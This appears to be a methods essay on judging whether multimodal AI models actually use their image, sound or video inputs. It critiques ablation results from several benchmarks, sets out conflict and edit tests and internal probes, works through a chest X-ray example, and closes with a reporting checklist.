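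A question can also require perception and still be easy to guess. GPT-4o scored 93% without images on the first version of MicroVQA, although Burgess and colleagues say most of its questions clearly require image analysis. One of their examples asks about a process inside a virus and includes a wrong option that describes a process on its surface. Anyone who knows some biology can rule that option out without seeing the microscope image, but a biologist given no options would have to look at it.

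Smartphone tasks give a similar result. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 709 tasks that people recorded in Android apps. At each step, a model receives a screenshot, the sound and a short video of the screen, and must choose the next action, such as tapping a button. Annotators looked at the screenshot alone and judged whether it was enough to determine the action. In one group of tasks, at least one step depended on sound or video, for example because the user wanted to tap "Share" when a narrator paused.

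Gemini 3 Pro completed 33.2% of these tasks with all its inputs and 17.2% with only screenshots. If the annotators were right, it must have guessed at least one step in each task it completed from screenshots. The drop suggests that it often used sound and video when it had them, and it may have used them even in tasks it could also complete without them.

The opposing view is that a small drop reflects a fault in the benchmark, whatever the model does. In *Cambrian-1*, which introduced the models that Madaan and colleagues later used, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared scores with and without images on many benchmarks. They treat several, including MMMU and AI2D, as weak tests of vision because the gap was under five points.

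If removing the images lowers a model's score by only three points, a high score is almost no evidence that the model can interpret images, even if it did use every image. This criticism of the benchmark is compatible with the view that the model uses the images. The two conflict only when someone takes the small gap as proof that the model can't interpret images, or defends the benchmark because its questions are about pictures.

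A large drop under ablation doesn't prove that a model reasons well from both inputs, either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, point out that a dataset can contain a trivial pattern that no partial-input model can find. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when the question contains the word "visible" and the scan has a hospital's logo in the corner, or when neither is true, and "no" otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, neither cue alone predicts the answer, but a model with both inputs can score 100% without any medical skill. Ablating either modality would then cause a large drop in accuracy, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence of medical reasoning that combines text and image.

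### Gains after removal

A rise in accuracy after removal doesn't always mean that the input was harmful. When Sun and colleagues removed the video from an *OmniAssistBench* task that involves giving advice suited to the user's surroundings, Gemini-3-Pro's score rose. They read its replies and found that it answered in ordinary speech without the video, but tended to list timestamps and descriptions of what it saw when it had the video. The grading rules penalise such lists because people don't talk that way. The task has only 20 questions, so chance may also have contributed.

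Asking for conversational answers in both conditions would probably remove this effect. Another solution is to grade content and style separately, which would also show whether the advice still suited the room after the visual input was removed.

Removing the sound raised all four models' scores on a different task, in which the user gives one instruction, such as a request to say when a friend arrives, and the model decides during each following clip whether to speak or stay quiet. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to background speech, which the models tended to mistake for new instructions. That is plausible, but the ablation also turned the user's spoken instruction into text, which may be easier to follow and remember. Keeping the background sound while giving the instruction as text would separate the two explanations. Counting how often each model stays quiet would also help, since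 a model that speaks less will do better whenever silence is correct.

Henry and colleagues report a gain that looks more like genuine interference. For tasks that the annotators considered solvable from the screenshots alone, they list these accuracies:

| Input | Gemini 2.5 Flash, right type of action | Gemini 2.5 Flash, right action and target | Qwen3-Omni, right type of action | Qwen3-Omni, right action and target |
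|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, sound and video | 73.9% | 39.3% | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| No sound | 76.0% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 34.9% |
| No video | 69.7% | 37.2% | 66.0% | 39.3% |
| Screenshot only | 72.1% | 48.3% | 66.2% | 38.5% |

(The text of the paper gives 40.8% and 49.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with all inputs and with the screenshot only, which is almost the same gain.)

Henry and colleagues conclude that irrelevant sound and video can interfere with a model's actions. Removing both raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9 points, which is too much to be chance. The gain is odd, though, because removing only the sound raised the score by 2.4 points and removing only the video lowered it by 2.1. If sound and video were separate distractions, we would expect almost no gain from removing both. For Qwen3-Omni, the video seems to account for the whole effect. Gemini 3 Pro shows no interference, scoring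 69.0% with all inputs and 68.9% with only the screenshot.

With only the screenshot, the affected models were better at details such as where to tap, but neither chose the right type of action more often. A distracting soundtrack is unlikely to be the reason a model misses a button, so the mere presence of other media may make these models less precise. To check this, the tester could send a silent soundtrack and a video that shows the same screenshot throughout. If accuracy stays low, the content of the sound and video isn't the cause.

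The gain can also depend on the mix of right answers, as it did when You and colleagues removed product titles in *PURE*.

### Different answers at the same accuracy

If removing a modality changes clearly more answers than rerunning the model on identical inputs does, but accuracy stays the same, the model responds to that modality. The remaining question is why the changed answers don't affect accuracy.

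Some models' scores fell little when the sound was removed, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because the models replaced one wrong answer with another. Their grading makes such changes easy to miss, because an answer that follows the instruction but gets the facts wrong still earns 40 points out of 100. MiniCPM-o-4.5 averaged 46 with all its inputs, so a large share of its answers must already have been wrong or incomplete, and it could give quite different ones without losing many points. Counting how often one wrong answer replaced another would test this explanation.

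Gains and losses can also cancel out between types of question. If adding photographs corrects 30 answers about colour and spoils 30 about distance, the model would be more accurate if it used them for colour and ignored them for distance.

### Conflicting inputs

To find out which of two inputs a model follows when it has both, the tester can make them disagree.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, call their version of this test Selective Modality Shifting. They start with a patient's medical image and written report, labelled abnormal, for example. They then replace either the report or the image with one from a patient with the opposite label, and keep the original label as the right answer. They tested six open models, two of them trained on medical data, on 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans that the models had to check for glaucoma.

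Exchanging the text lowered accuracy far below random guessing, which means the models usually followed the new text. Exchanging the images had little effect. The researchers also report the negative flip rate, which was above 0.75 for Qwen2-VL on the X-rays when the text was exchanged. They describe it as the fraction of correct answers that become wrong, with a maximum of 1. But their formula divides by the number of all cases, so the rate can't be higher than the model's original accuracy, even if every correct answer becomes wrong.

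Restrepo and colleagues conclude that the models frequently disregard critical visual cues. The test shows a clear preference for text, but this preference might be sensible. In the same study, many of the models still worked with the text alone and did much worse with the image alone. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time from the text and 60% of the time from the image, and that its errors are independent. When the two disagree on a yes/no question:

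text right, image wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

image right, text wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The text is right in six out of seven disagreements, so a model that weighs its evidence perfectly would always follow the text. In this test, that model would look completely biased toward text.

The results still matter for patient safety, because if someone files a report under the wrong patient, these models will usually repeat it, often with high confidence. The test can't show whether a model uses the image when there is no conflict. An ordinary image ablation on only the inconclusive records in both datasets would test this better. It would also be fairer to let the model answer "the report and the image disagree", since a doctor would want to know that.

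### Edits that change the right answer

The most direct way to test a claim that a model uses an input correctly is to make a small change to the input that changes the right answer. For example, a tester could change a yellow banana in a photograph to green and leave everything else the same.

As with Goyal and colleagues' paired photographs, a model that ignores the image can't get both versions right, so it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. A model that guesses at random among four options gets both right in about 6% of pairs (1/4 × 1/4). A control edit of similar size, such as changing the colour of the plate, should leave the answer unchanged.

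*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a benchmark of generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a cat larger than a house. Each picture has six questions with five options. Eight models scored between 26 and 45 points lower on these pictures than on a separate, unpaired set of ordinary ones. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03% on the unusual pictures and 86.08% on the ordinary ones. People scored 96.04% on the unusual pictures.

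The gap is larger than it would be for single questions, because a picture counts as correct only if the model answers all six questions about it correctly. If the six were equally hard and the errors independent, GPT-4.1 would be right on about 92% of single questions about unusual pictures (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.60) and 98% of those about ordinary ones. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which had one of the largest gaps, the figures would be 85% and 96%.

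The comparison set also has different pictures and one easier type of question. In place of the question about what is strange in the picture, it has one about common sense. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with noise, the models still averaged over 95% on that question. This is good evidence that it can be answered without the picture, but it would be the partial-input fallacy to conclude that the models don't look at ordinary pictures. (The scoring software also records option A whenever it finds no letter in an answer, so a model that objects to the noise gets credit if A happens to be right.)

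Wrong answers would be more informative than accuracy here. If a model is shown a black banana and answers "yellow", its learned association of bananas with yellow has probably overridden the image. If it answers "brown", it may just have misjudged the colour.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use a closer comparison and check whether the result predicts mistakes on ordinary photographs. They take a photograph of, say, a desk with a monitor, a mouse and a keyboard, and erase the keyboard with an image editor. Then they ask whether there is a keyboard. The right answer is now "no", but the rest of the scene suggests "yes". As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the same edited photograph, such as a giraffe. The score is:

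reliance on the scene = error on the erased object − error on the unrelated object

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 30% for the keyboard and 4% for the giraffe, its score is 26 points. Subtracting the control removes most of the effect of a general tendency to answer "yes" and of any editing damage that affects both questions equally.

If a model reports a keyboard that is absent from the image because the image shows a monitor and a mouse, it is relying on one feature of the image. Deleting the image might well lower the model's accuracy on other questions, but an ordinary ablation wouldn't reveal that the model uses the image badly.

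This score ranked 18 models in an order similar to how often they reported absent objects in unedited photographs. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 18 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. It hardly changed when Mohammad and Younis held the models' tendency to answer "yes" constant. However, Mohammad and Younis had designed the score using these same 18 models.

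On a second set, 1,341 web images from a collection chosen to provoke such mistakes, the tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor than reliance (correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 across 30 models). Among the nine models not used to design the score, reliance added no predictive power once this tendency was held constant, though nine is a small sample.

Mohammad and Younis also measured reliance on misleading text pasted into the image. Its correlation with reliance on the scene was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20, so a model's score for one feature is a weak predictor of its score for the other. An edit test therefore has to use the feature that the claim is about. For example, a model that does well when keyboards are erased may still answer wrongly when shown a misleading label.

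### Looking inside the network

A tester with access to a model's internals can check what information reaches each stage of the network and what happens when they remove some of it there.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal vectors. *Mirage Probes* uses probes to predict, from a run with the image, whether the model's answer is "mirage-like". The paper labels an answer "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image says that it can't answer or is unsure. It leaves out cases between the two.

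To prevent the probes from simply recognising the topic, they were trained on pairs of responses with opposite labels, both answering rewordings of the same question about the same image. On three benchmarks combined, a simple probe was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that saw only the text scored 64.9% and 52.2%, respectively. The internal vectors therefore seem to contain some information about the label beyond the wording, but not much.

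Another type of probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, did much better, with 91.8% and 77.4%. But the label depends on what the model writes without the image, so this probe may partly be detecting the model's statement that the image is missing, which would make the result close to circular.

The labeling also relies on the partial-input fallacy. If a model guesses "pneumonia" without the X-ray and then correctly identifies pneumonia on the X-ray, it can still be labeled "mirage-like". The researchers acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their findings correlational, and that they still need to intervene in the network to establish causes.

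One such intervention is to copy internal vectors from a run on one image into a run on another image with the same question. If the answer changes to the one that fits the first image, the copied vectors carry information that the model uses, which a probe alone can't establish.

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) tests both what the network carries and what affects its output, using five models that receive speech or images through an encoder. Probes at the last layer of the speech model Ultravox identified the speaker 22 times as often as chance, so information about the speaker was still present at that layer.

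He then removed information from the vectors that enter the language model. The procedure finds the directions in which these vectors vary most, and compares the variation in each direction *u* with that of ordinary text:

alignment of *u* = variance of text vectors along *u* / variance of speech or image vectors along *u*

A value near 1 means that the language model has met this kind of variation in text. Directions with a value below 0.5 count as specific to speech or images. The procedure removes them from each vector *z* by subtracting its component along each one:

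new *z* = *z* − sum over removed directions of (*z* · *u*) *u*

In Qwen2-Audio, five speech-specific directions contained 97.6% of the variance. Removing them lowered the model's loss by 0.1%, a slight improvement. Removing five directions shared with text, which contained only 1.8% of the variance, raised the loss by 1.0%. Billa concludes that the speech-specific variation acts as noise that interferes with the model. He found similar improvements for models whose encoders had not been trained to match text.

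An improvement of 0.1% is very small, so it is safer to say that the model could do without these directions than that they did harm. A direction can also vary a lot without carrying useful information, just as a recording's loudness can vary without having any bearing on what the speaker says. The result also depends on the task, because a direction that is useless for predicting words might be essential for recognising an angry voice.

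In a further experiment that supports this, Billa trained one model to recognise emotions, and its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 61.8%. With six emotions to choose from, guessing would score about 17%. Before this training, deleting the sound would have had almost no effect on accuracy, because the model hadn't learned to use the information about emotion in it. It would have been wrong to conclude that the recordings, or even the model's internal vectors, lacked that information.

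### From the first drop to the final wording

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model uses chest X-rays. The test set has 600 four-option questions, each with an X-ray and a short clinical note. The model gets 468 right (78%) with both inputs and 324 right (54%) when the tester deletes the X-rays. The tester might first conclude that the model relies on X-rays for 24 points of its accuracy.

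The outputs show that the model refused to answer 60 questions when the X-ray was missing. When asked again and allowed to guess, it answered 24 of them correctly. This raised its accuracy without X-rays to 348 out of 600, or 58%, which is 20 points below its 78% accuracy with them. Always choosing the most common answer would score 31%, so without X-rays the model keeps (58 − 31) / (78 − 31), or 57%, of its advantage over that strategy.

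The tester then replaces the X-ray with a grey image, which gives 57% accuracy, and with another patient's X-ray, which gives 50%. Deletion and the grey image give similar results, so the 20-point drop probably isn't caused by the particular method used. The lower score with the wrong X-ray suggests that it sometimes leads the model to a wrong answer when the note alone would have given the right one.

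Between the two runs, 162 answers changed from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. The paired calculation gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, so accuracy dropped by about 16 to 24 points.

The tester also splits the questions by type:

| Type of question | Questions | With X-ray | Without X-ray | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease or injury | 450 | 72.7% | 46.7% | 26 points |
| Tubes and other devices | 150 | 94% | 92% | 2 points |

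The notes often mention devices ("chest tube placed on Monday"), so the model could answer questions about devices from the notes whether or not it uses the X-ray. The result therefore doesn't show that the model fails to use the X-ray for these questions.

The tester collects 80 pairs of X-rays, one taken while a patient had a chest tube and the other after its removal. Both X-rays in a pair come with the same note, which mentions only the tube's placement. The model answers correctly for both X-rays in 52 pairs (65%, with a margin of error of about 10 points). In 22 pairs it answers "chest tube" both times, and in the other six it makes other mistakes. As a control, the tester uses pairs taken on different days with the tube in place in both, and the model rarely changes its answer.

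So the model usually does look for the tube, although deleting the X-ray made almost no difference. It also misses the removal of a tube often enough to worry a hospital. The final wording could be:

Removing the X-rays lowered accuracy on these 600 questions from 78% to 58% when we allowed the model to guess (95% interval for the drop: 16 to 24 points). Nearly all of the loss was on questions about disease or injury. The notes alone were enough for most questions about devices. When the X-ray showed that a chest tube mentioned in the note had been removed, the model answered correctly both before and after the removal in 65% of 80 pairs.

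This is longer than the first draft, but it describes only what the tester measured. It doesn't cover how the model would perform with another hospital's notes, or whether the model reads X-rays as a radiologist does.

### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model, the data and the exact statement under test, written before the results are in |
| Replacement | What took the place of the input, whether the model met such inputs in training, and the scores for at least one alternative |
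| Prompt | The full wording in every condition, including whether the model knew that the input was missing, and any difference in reasoning settings |
| Refusals | Counts of refusals, empty outputs and unreadable answers in every condition, and how the score treats them |
| Chance level | The score for guessing and for always giving the most common answer |
| Interval | The number of questions, the changes in each direction, and a paired margin of error that allows for questions about the same image |
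| Subsets | Scores by type of question and by right answer, with the size of each group |
| Second method | A conflict test for a claim about which input the model follows, an edit that changes the right answer for a claim about correct use, an internal intervention for a claim about what the network carries, or the strongest available model without the input for a claim about a benchmark |
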